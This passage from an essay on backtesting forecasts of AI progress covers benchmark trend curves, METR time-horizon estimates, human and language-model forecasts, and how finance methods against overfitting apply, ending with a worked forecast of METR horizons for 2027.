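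*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint, objects that this edge is only a shifted Brier score. When all systems answer the same questions, subtracting the market's error changes every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. The edge is still informative because zero means that a system's error equals the market's, a comparison that a raw Brier score alone doesn't provide.

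The edge can also be negative when a system's forecasts contain useful information. Suppose *d*(*y* − *c*) averages 0.004 and *d*² averages 0.010. The system's edge is 0.008 − 0.010 = −0.002, which is worse than the market. But someone who moved only 40% of the way from the price to the system's forecast would have an edge of 0.0032 − 0.0016 = 0.0016. The forecasts contain information that the price lacks, but they move too far from the price. The preprint estimates this kind of added information over 25 ForecastBench rounds and finds almost none from leading models. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though that estimate comes from a single round.

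If a system sees the market price, its score doesn't show how well it forecasts without the crowd's help. Many useful questions have no market, including most of those in FABench. A tester who cares about such questions also needs scores from runs without the price, as ForecastBench has for its own models.

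## Retrospective tests of forecasts about AI progress

Forecasts about AI progress come from fitted curves, language models and people. Some researchers fit a curve to past scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) and extend it. Others ask a language model which research idea will work or how well a new system will do. Human forecasters publish predictions, which they or their critics later review. A curve can't memorize outcomes as a language model can, but the person who fits it may already know the later scores.

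### Curves fitted to benchmark scores

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) tested whether training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, predicts scores on a large collection of language tasks called BIG-Bench. Owen fitted curves to smaller models and extended them to models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on a set of hard tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. The test held out larger models rather than later ones, so it doesn't show how well such a curve predicts scores at a future date.

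*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) fitted curves to about 100 public models from many developers. It found that a few underlying abilities account for the differences between models, and used simpler benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. The method needs some scores from a new model family before it can predict others, so it can't forecast systems that don't exist yet.

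Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoided this by starting from the release date. Their two-step method first predicts a model's general ability *z* with a straight line, then converts it into a benchmark score *y* with an S-shaped curve *σ* that stays between 0 and 1:

$$z = c \times \text{date} + d, \qquad y = \sigma(e z + f)$$

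They measured general ability using either Elo, a rating based on people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies, or a common factor, the weighted mix of benchmark scores that best separates strong models from weak ones. They also tried versions that used training compute in place of the date, and one-step versions without *z*.

The backtest of the six methods used 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the best models of each period on six benchmarks. An error of 0.10 means that predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

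| Starting from | One step | Through Elo | Through the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

Few models were the best of their period, so the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 may be due to chance. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts that followed extended almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about the method's accuracy over longer periods.

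They then used release date and Elo, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all leading models. They forecast that agents with the best available tools and prompts would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in January 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the forecast. Assuming no change from an earlier Claude model's 62% would have given a forecast 19 points too low, so the curve was clearly useful. However, this is one score on one benchmark, and the S-curve limits how far a forecast of 87% can be too low.

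The other forecasts for the same month were 66% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering where a score of 1 matches an expert. The RE-Bench forecast has become hard to check because of a change in scoring. The evaluation organisation METR now uses RE-Bench tasks in a larger suite and converts each score into a pass or a failure, so its results can't be compared with a forecast of the average score.

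### The time-horizon trend

METR's best-known measure expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks lasting from a second to 30 hours, then had models attempt the same tasks. They fitted a curve for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

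Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, although it may finish much faster.

For models released from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues also checked that the trend from 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. That check extends the recent trend backwards into data they already had, so it couldn't show whether progress would speed up.

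Progress did speed up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks, up from about one hour in March 2025. The table projects the one-hour starting point forward 20 months at several growth rates from the 2025 paper.

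| Doubling time | Where it came from | Horizon forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | Slow end of the interval | 6 hours |
| 207 days | Trend since 2019 | 8 hours |
| 166 days | Fast end of the interval | 13 hours |
| 143 days | Models from 2024 only | 19 hours |
| 70 days | SWE-bench Verified | 420 hours |

The main trend's forecast was too low by a factor of more than three, and the measured 27 hours lies outside its interval. The interval covers uncertainty about the past trend, not the chance that the trend would change. Kwa and colleagues warned that progress might have accelerated since 2024, and the forecast based on that year's 143-day doubling time came much closer. But anyone who picks that forecast now is choosing among five after seeing the result.

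The forecast also depends on the starting point. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Extending the 207-day trend from o3 gives about 13 hours, which is still too low. Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach that length around September 2027.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these figures depend on the human timings, which come from a limited number of people and exclude failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is therefore better established than the figure of 27 hours.

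Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the fast growth around 2024, when models' horizons were rising through this range, may have come from measuring ability in human time, but that can't explain why growth stayed fast beyond 30 minutes.

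### Language models asked about AI research

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict which of two research ideas will work better. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and recorded which one did better on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 newer ones. Its accuracy rose from about 52% to 77%.

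The researchers took several precautions against leakage. Every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's stated cutoff. The search tool returned only papers published before that date, and the descriptions of the ideas left out all results. Later findings may still have leaked in, because the tool could have downloaded revised versions of old preprints.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether their system relied on shortcuts. A paper's own method usually beats the older methods it is compared with, so a model could score well by always choosing the newer idea. Accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, which is evidence against this shortcut. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system. A language model then proposed 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring specialised methods.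 On average, accuracy was 81% on pairs where the shortcut would have given the right answer and 69% on the rest.

Part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from more consistent answers rather than better predictions. Wen and colleagues showed each system every pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under this rule, tossing a coin each time would score 25% on average, and always choosing the first idea would score zero. The untrained model's 52% is therefore well above random guessing.

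On 45 pairs, the system got 29 right, compared with 22 for the majority vote of five experts. The difference is only seven pairs, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Using the best expert on each topic gives 27 right, but this overstates those experts' accuracy because they were chosen by their results on the same pairs.

The cleanest test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, whose outcomes can't have been in the training data or on the web. The system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the system beats chance.

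A language model can also know a lot about AI systems before anyone tests them on a given benchmark. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) asked language models to estimate how well named systems would do. The models ranked 77% to 80% of pairs correctly, and for Claude almost all of this knowledge came from the system's name. Such knowledge helps prediction but complicates a backtest. If a question dated early 2025 mentions "GPT-5", it reveals which product came next, and the model may have read how that product performed.

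Accuracy fell for newer systems, as it would if the models were relying on information from their training data. But a simple statistical model that used only features of the systems' names lost about as much accuracy, so newer systems may just be harder to rank.

Live questions avoid this problem. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models to forecast benchmark scores after April 2026. All the models predicted gains, but the size of the predicted gains varied widely on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. Agreement that scores will rise is little evidence of skill, since the best score on an unchanged benchmark can't fall.

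### Human forecasts, looked back on

Forecasting tournaments have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores for the following summer, and reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but it scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

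In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, but these reflect one surprising event, and any cautious forecaster would score poorly on a set of questions about famous breakthroughs.

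Other forecasts were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August. The best score was about 75%, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

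The verdict on a long forecast can change depending on when it is checked. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged from evidence inside Anthropic that progress was several months ahead of the same scenario. He considered how much AI speeds up AI research, not SWE-bench, so the two verdicts are compatible.

Similarly, in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. Seven weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The November measurement of 27 hours is close to her original forecast and far below the revision. She may have reacted too strongly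 to one uncertain estimate, although the year isn't over and METR had changed its tasks.

### Shared causes and remembered benchmarks

Scores on most benchmarks rise for the same reasons, such as larger training runs and better training methods. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding that one common factor explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their forecasts for SWE-bench, Cybench and RE-Bench all depend on one predicted Elo trend, so if that trend changes, all three will be wrong. If the errors of 20 benchmark forecasts had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the effective number of questions would be 20/(1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

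The data also come from few sources. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) assembled a record of 62 AI systems, in which 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon work. Only seven systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute, because developers of closed models often keep the compute secret and none of the open models in the record had a time horizon.

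People remember benchmarks on which progress was interesting. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language models, includes GLUE, a language test on which the best listed score rose from 80.5 to 88.5 between October 2018 and July 2019. A benchmark that nobody improved on or cared about would probably not appear in it. If a forecaster backtests a rule of fast progress on famous benchmarks, this survivorship bias will make the rule look more accurate than it is.

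The way people build benchmarks adds to the effect. Kwa and colleagues point out that the creators of Humanity's Last Exam kept problems that the best models of the time got wrong. Scores on such a test start low by design and have plenty of room to rise.

Records can also disappear. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) relies on benchmark scores that researchers copied from the site Papers with Code shortly before it shut down.

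### New measurements and ceilings

In January 2026 METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1, which had more tasks. Costa compared seven systems that had scores on both. The slope of the new horizons against the old, on a logarithmic scale, was 1.206, so a system with twice another's horizon in version 1.0 would have about 2.3 times its horizon in version 1.1. If that held for every system, a doubling time of 207 days would become 172 days without any change in the models. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.02 to 1.39, and seven systems are too few to determine the size of the effect.

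Smaller changes can also alter the results used to score forecasts. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12 after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues got 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools, while another team got 62% with better ones, so a forecast of a model's score has no single right answer unless it specifies the tools.

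Tests become less informative as models approach the top score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on the old task suite are unreliable. That suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A curve fitted to capped scores will suggest that progress is slowing even if ability is still growing.

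### Targets, unreleased models and delayed results

Developers try to raise the scores that others are forecasting. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the release of reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that tasks with checkable answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR's November update supports this caution. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of those evaluations useful.

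Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He compared time horizons for 80% success, extrapolated from benchmarks, with OpenAI's and Google's measurements on their internal tasks. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The gap may come partly from differences in how the companies define and time a task, but it is large enough to suggest that a trend can forecast a benchmark accurately and still be a poor guide to useful work.

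The strongest models may also be missing from the public record. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 and published its summary of the evaluation (2026) on 9 November. Suppose forecasters had been asked whether a model stronger than Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks would exist by the end of September. Based on the public record at that date, the answer would have seemed to be no, although METR already had access to such a model.

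Published evidence about AI progress can still have gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR also doesn't measure every public model. Its time-horizon page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured, so a gap in the chart doesn't mean that progress paused.

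### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

In October 2025, a forecaster had no earlier scores on the Remote Labor Index to extrapolate from, but could have borrowed a trend from another benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 62% to 87% in about a year, which multiplies the odds of success by four. At that rate, the Remote Labor Index score would have risen from 2.5% to about 10% in 13 months, but the actual rise was much larger and multiplied the odds by 27.

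The forecaster had reasons to expect more than 2.5%. Horizons on software tasks were growing quickly, and scores on new, hard benchmarks had often risen fast. But those facts gave little basis for choosing between 10% and 40%, so an honest forecast would have needed a range that included both.

The result also depended on one model, Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in Anthropic's table, so a question about the best score could have had a very different answer if its deadline had been shortly before Fable 5.2's release.

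Anyone who builds a backtest from the index now knows both scores and can fit a curve to them. They may also have chosen the index because it rose so much. A language model has a further advantage from its training data. Claude Fable 5.1, with its June 2026 cutoff, can't have learned the November result in training, but its training data may cover eight months of progress after October 2025 that nobody forecasting at that time could have seen.

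## Which finance methods work for forecasts of AI progress

Finance researchers developed methods to guard against misleading backtests in markets, which have daily prices and long records. Most AI benchmarks are only a few years old, and their scores tend to rise together, so forecasters of AI progress have to check whether each method works on this data before using it.

Some researchers have already proposed applying ideas from finance to related problems. Paleka and colleagues compare web pages that change after publication to Enron's restated profits, and link question sets written from later news to survivorship bias. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends always training on earlier data and testing on later data, with a gap between them to keep out commentary written after the event. Both papers concern language models that forecast events or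 share returns, and neither applies the methods to forecasts of AI progress. The verdicts in this table are therefore inferences from what each method needs, not published findings.

| Method | What it needs | What AI-progress data offer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as first published | Dated copies of every figure | Some archives, often without test settings | Works with changes |
| Full historical lists | Everything that existed at the time, and what became of it | No central list; abandoned benchmarks lack later scores | Works with changes |
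| Gap between training and test data | Links between dates that fade within the gap | A trend whose speed changes | Works with changes |
| Correction for the number of tries | A count of tries and many independent results | Countable tries, very few independent results | Works, but few methods could pass |
| Hold-out | Results the researcher hasn't seen | Only future results | Works for future results |
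| Symmetric block splitting | Blocks of time that resemble each other | One rising trend | Fails |
| Resampling | Interchangeable units | Similar tasks, dissimilar dates | Works for tasks, fails for dates |

### Scores as first published

Point-in-time data work well for forecasts of AI progress if someone saved the scores with their dates. METR does this for time horizons. Its page offers version 1.0, from March 2025, and the current version 1.1, along with the raw data and the analysis code.

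For most benchmarks, the archive also needs the test settings. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the difference to test settings, but in such cases it often can't tell which setting is responsible because many testers don't report their prompts. A forecaster who used 55% as the starting point and 65% as a later result would record a ten-point gain even though the model hadn't changed.

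The scale of a combined index can also change. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but Epoch AI may revise these reference points as it adds models and benchmarks. A forecast that the best model will reach 160 has a clear meaning only if the forecaster saves the scale with it.

Some historical scores also didn't exist on the dates they describe. METR's chart starts with models from 2019, but METR first published time horizons in March 2025. A backtest that uses the chart with an as-of date in 2022 would therefore include measurements that nobody had then. The point-in-time record of time horizons is less than two years long.

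### Benchmarks that people stopped using

To avoid survivorship bias, a backtest has to include the benchmarks that people abandoned and those on which models reached the top score. Ordinary data cleaning can remove them. When Epoch AI measured how closely benchmarks agree, it kept only a set in which every two benchmarks had at least five models in common. This filter makes sense for estimating correlations, but a backtest on the same set would leave out benchmarks that few developers used.

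Finance researchers can fill in the missing returns of a bankrupt company because they know its shareholders lost their money. An abandoned benchmark has no later scores, though a forecaster can sometimes create them by running newer models on the old questions. This has no equivalent in finance, and it works only if both the questions and the models are still available.

The list of benchmarks in a backtest should follow a rule that uses only information from the as-of date, such as including every benchmark that at least three developers had reported on in the previous year. Benchmarks near their maximum score should stay on the list, because removing them would favour forecasters who always expect large gains.

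### A gap between training and testing

Leaving a gap between the training and test data removes some leaks completely. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) simulated 3,000 days of random returns and tested predictions of the return over the following 20 days. The prediction for each day copied the outcome of the most similar day in the training data. Even though the returns were random, the predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the outcomes, because neighbouring 20-day periods share most of their days. Excluding the 10 days on either side of the test day from the training data cut the correlation to 0.012, and excluding 16 brought it to about zero.

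Li proves that a gap between training and test data limits the harm from training on later data to whatever dependence remains across the gap. This helps when the dependence fades quickly, but not when the process changes, because a method fitted to later data already reflects the new conditions. The acceleration that Epoch AI found around 2024 is such a change. A curve fitted to scores from 2025 and tested on scores from 2023 reflects it however long the gap is, so the forecaster has to fit on earlier data and test on later data.

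A language model that forecasts AI progress also needs a gap between its training cutoff and the scores it predicts. The usual gap of a few months may be too short for AI benchmarks if the evaluator measures it to a score's official publication date. Developers finish training a model before they release it, and outside testers may have results weeks before they publish them, so a preprint or forum post could mention a score early. The evaluator should instead measure to the earliest date on which the score could have appeared in writing.

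### Why 24 benchmarks count as two

Researchers can correct for the number of tries only if they have a record of them. A paper that the investment firm AQR presents on its website recommends disclosing the results a researcher discarded, so that readers can judge how likely the best result is to be false. Forecasters of AI progress can do this easily by logging every curve, starting year and group of models they try.

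The difficulty is the small number of independent results. Suppose a forecaster tests a method on 24 benchmarks at one date, and its errors on any two have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of benchmarks is

$$\frac{24}{1 + 23 \times 0.5} = 1.92$$

Adding benchmarks hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.5 the effective number can never exceed two. More scores on each benchmark don't help either. They make each measurement more precise, but all the forecasts will still be too low if overall progress was faster than expected. According to METR (2026), its suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and each model typically attempts every task eight times, so it takes roughly 1,800 attempts to produce one time horizon for one model.

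The correlation of 0.5 is a plausible assumption. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which the average correlation between tests was 0.56 and 0.73. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the higher figure comes from 591 models on twelve tests. Epoch AI's median correlation is also 0.73, and it is nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as between those of the same kind (0.79).

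*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) used a different measure, which counts the separate directions in which models' scores vary. The paper found 1.7 such directions in the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. If every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated, this would imply a correlation of about 0.7, and the effective number of benchmarks would be 1.3 for those six and 1.4 for 24.

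These figures describe models' scores, but the calculation requires the correlation between forecast errors, which none of these studies measured. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, so general progress raises the correlations between scores. A good forecast already accounts for general progress, so its errors would be less correlated than the scores. But even if the correlation between errors were only 0.2, 24 benchmarks would provide only as much information as about 4.3 independent ones.

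With so few independent results, luck can give a method a very large lead. Suppose a forecaster tries 100 equally good methods, and each method's error on a benchmark differs from the average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the benchmarks were independent, the best method would lead the average by about 5 points:

$$2.53 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 5.2 \qquad\qquad 2.53 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{1.92}} \approx 18.3$$

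With a correlation of 0.5, it would lead by about 18 points. Pimpale and colleagues compared only six methods in their backtest, and the best two differed by 1.3 points. The correction is valid for AI forecasts, but almost no realistic improvement could pass it with results from a single date. More dates would help, although a record of less than two years contains only three separate six-month forecasts.

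### Splitting one rising trend

Future results are the only reliable hold-out for forecasts of AI progress. A hold-out needs results that the researcher doesn't already know, and anyone who follows AI knows roughly how the main benchmarks have moved. It also needs a lot of data. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using a hold-out with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. By comparison, Fithian's reanalysis of time horizons covered 26 models.

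Bailey and colleagues' own alternative, symmetric block splitting, fits a rising trend even less well. It chooses on half of the blocks and tests on the other half, then swaps the halves, so for every split that chooses on earlier results and tests on later ones, another does the reverse.

Suppose a forecaster compares two methods over four blocks of time, and progress speeds up after block B. The table gives the methods' average errors in percentage points.

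| Method | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Last year's trend | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The long-run trend does better on blocks A and B, and last year's trend does better on C and D, so the method chosen on either pair does worse on the other. In the other four splits, each half has one slow block and one fast block, and last year's trend wins both halves. The chosen method therefore fails in two of six splits, which puts the estimated probability of overfitting at 33%. If the forecaster cuts the same record into 16 blocks with the same errors, the estimate rises to 62%.

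Neither number measures how well a method chosen on past data will perform on later data. Only one of the six splits tests this, by choosing the method on the earlier blocks and scoring it on the later ones, and the chosen method failed in that split. With 16 blocks, only one split in 12,870 tests it.

In finance, the method compares finished track records, so each trading rule can have used only earlier prices. A forecaster can likewise supply errors from forecasts that used only earlier scores. This avoids fitting curves to later data, but the choice between methods still depends on later results, and the blocks still differ from each other. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that strong dependence over time can obscure the result. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* adds that the test sets are highly correlated, so thousands of splits provide much less evidence than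 their number suggests.

Testing only on data later than the training data avoids these problems but uses less of the record. Li proves that the smallest training set and the data used for testing can't add up to more than 100% of the record, so a forecaster who tests on the last 40% can fit the first curve to at most 60%.

### Does resampling have the same problem?

White's Reality Check resamples past data in a different order, so on raw benchmark scores it would put scores from 2026 before scores from 2021 and destroy the trend. A forecaster could instead resample the errors of past forecasts. This is better if each forecast used only earlier data, but it treats errors from before and after the 2024 acceleration as interchangeable. There are also only a few errors to draw from, so the resampled histories would be nearly identical.

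Resampling works better on data from a single date. A tester can resample METR's tasks in whole families to estimate how much a model's time horizon depends on the choice of tasks. This estimate covers measurement error but not the risk that the trend will change.

Evidence from other time series supports the same conclusion. *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* (2021) cites a comparison in which splitting data into blocks worked well for series that behaved the same way throughout, while repeated hold-outs performed adequately for series that didn't.

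### How markets differ from AI progress

A trading strategy can always be compared with the forecast implied by market prices, which are set every trading day, but capability forecasts seldom have a market to compare with. Paleka and colleagues mention an exception on the betting site Manifold, where people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. For most benchmarks, the forecaster has to supply the baselines, such as a forecast of no change and a continuation of the long-run trend. These are easier to beat than a market price, particularly the forecast of no change when scores are rising.

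Traders and AI developers also react differently to a known pattern. Bailey and colleagues point out that competition between traders weakens the patterns that strategies rely on. AI developers have an incentive to reinforce a trend, so if a benchmark attracts attention, they may work harder on it and the forecast gain may arrive early. Discounting a past trend, as investors do, could then make a forecast worse. This difference is plausible but undemonstrated, since none of the evidence shows that publishing a forecast sped up progress on a benchmark.

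### The case for simple trend lines

One could argue that most of these precautions are unnecessary when extending a straight line, because a line has only a starting level and a slope and so has little room to fit noise. Bailey and colleagues themselves note that Newton needed no statistical tests for gravity, because the effect was so much larger than the noise. The growth in time horizons is also large, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis hardly changed the doubling time. METR considers several other changes to its model relatively unlikely to move its estimates outside their published ranges.

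The objection is partly right, because a trend line is much less prone to overfitting than the best of 8,800 trading rules. But the forecaster chooses the starting year, the models, the success rate and the shape of the curve. Three starting years, three groups of models, two success rates and two shapes make 36 versions of the trend line, though many would be nearly the same.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight line appears almost automatically because METR adds models that it expects to set records, developers work to improve on similar tasks, and the formula turns each newly solved task into a longer horizon. This could explain why the points lie near a line, but it doesn't determine the slope. The doubling time has roughly halved since METR's first estimate, so the slope depends on what models can do.

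Extra parameters can also improve a method. Fithian's more flexible estimates of time horizons did better than METR's on results held back from the fitting. But that test measured how well the estimates described existing models. For forecasts, the greater danger is that the slope changes, and a line with two parameters is as vulnerable to that as a complicated curve.

### A forecast from start to finish

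Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a forecaster wants to predict METR's time horizons for spring 2027. The steps below combine the finance methods that also work for forecasts of AI progress.

1. Write the question. What is the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have published for a public model by 20 May 2027? The forecaster also decides now what to do if METR changes its tasks. If METR publishes results on both sets, the old set counts, and otherwise the question is void.

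2. Save the evidence. This means dated copies of METR's page, raw data, code and test settings, as well as a list of the models it skipped.

3. List the methods before scoring any of them. Here they are no change, a doubling every 207 days and a doubling every 143 days. Kwa and colleagues published both growth rates in March 2025, so later results couldn't have influenced them. The forecaster adds the new rate of 3.6 months, which is too recent to backtest, and logs anything tried later.

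4. Test forwards, starting each forecast from the latest record. The table gives time horizons in hours.

| Forecast period | No change | 207-day doubling | 143-day doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to August 2025 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 12 |
| February to November 2026 | 12 | 30 | 45 | 27 |

The typical error (root mean square, on a scale of doublings) was a factor of 3.2 for forecasting no change, 1.9 for the 207-day rate and 1.7 for the 143-day rate. Both trends did better than forecasting no change, but three forecasts are too few to tell which trend is better. METR also changed its tasks twice during these months. It first estimated the February figure at 14.5 hours, and starting from that estimate would raise the last two forecasts to 36 and 55 hours.

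5. Set the forecast and its range. From Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 27 hours on 20 November, the three growth rates lead to 50, 65 and 86 hours six months later. The forecaster takes the middle one. Its past misses averaged 0.78 doublings, and with only three of them, an 80% range should extend 1.64 times as far in each direction. That is a factor of 2.4, or about 27 to 157 hours. A published record can't fall, so the bottom of the range means no new record.

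6. Publish the forecast with its date, the saved data and the log of tries. The forecaster gives a median of 65 hours, a 67% chance of more than 50 hours and a 24% chance of more than 100. Cotra's forecast of January 2026 is a good model. She explained that she had raised the median from somewhat under 20 hours to 24 because progress might have accelerated. When she changed her mind, the original stayed online, so readers can score both.

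In May, the forecaster calculates Brier scores for the two probabilities and counts them as one result, because both depend on the same time horizon. The forecaster uses the same rule for the next forecast and logs any change to the rule as a new try.
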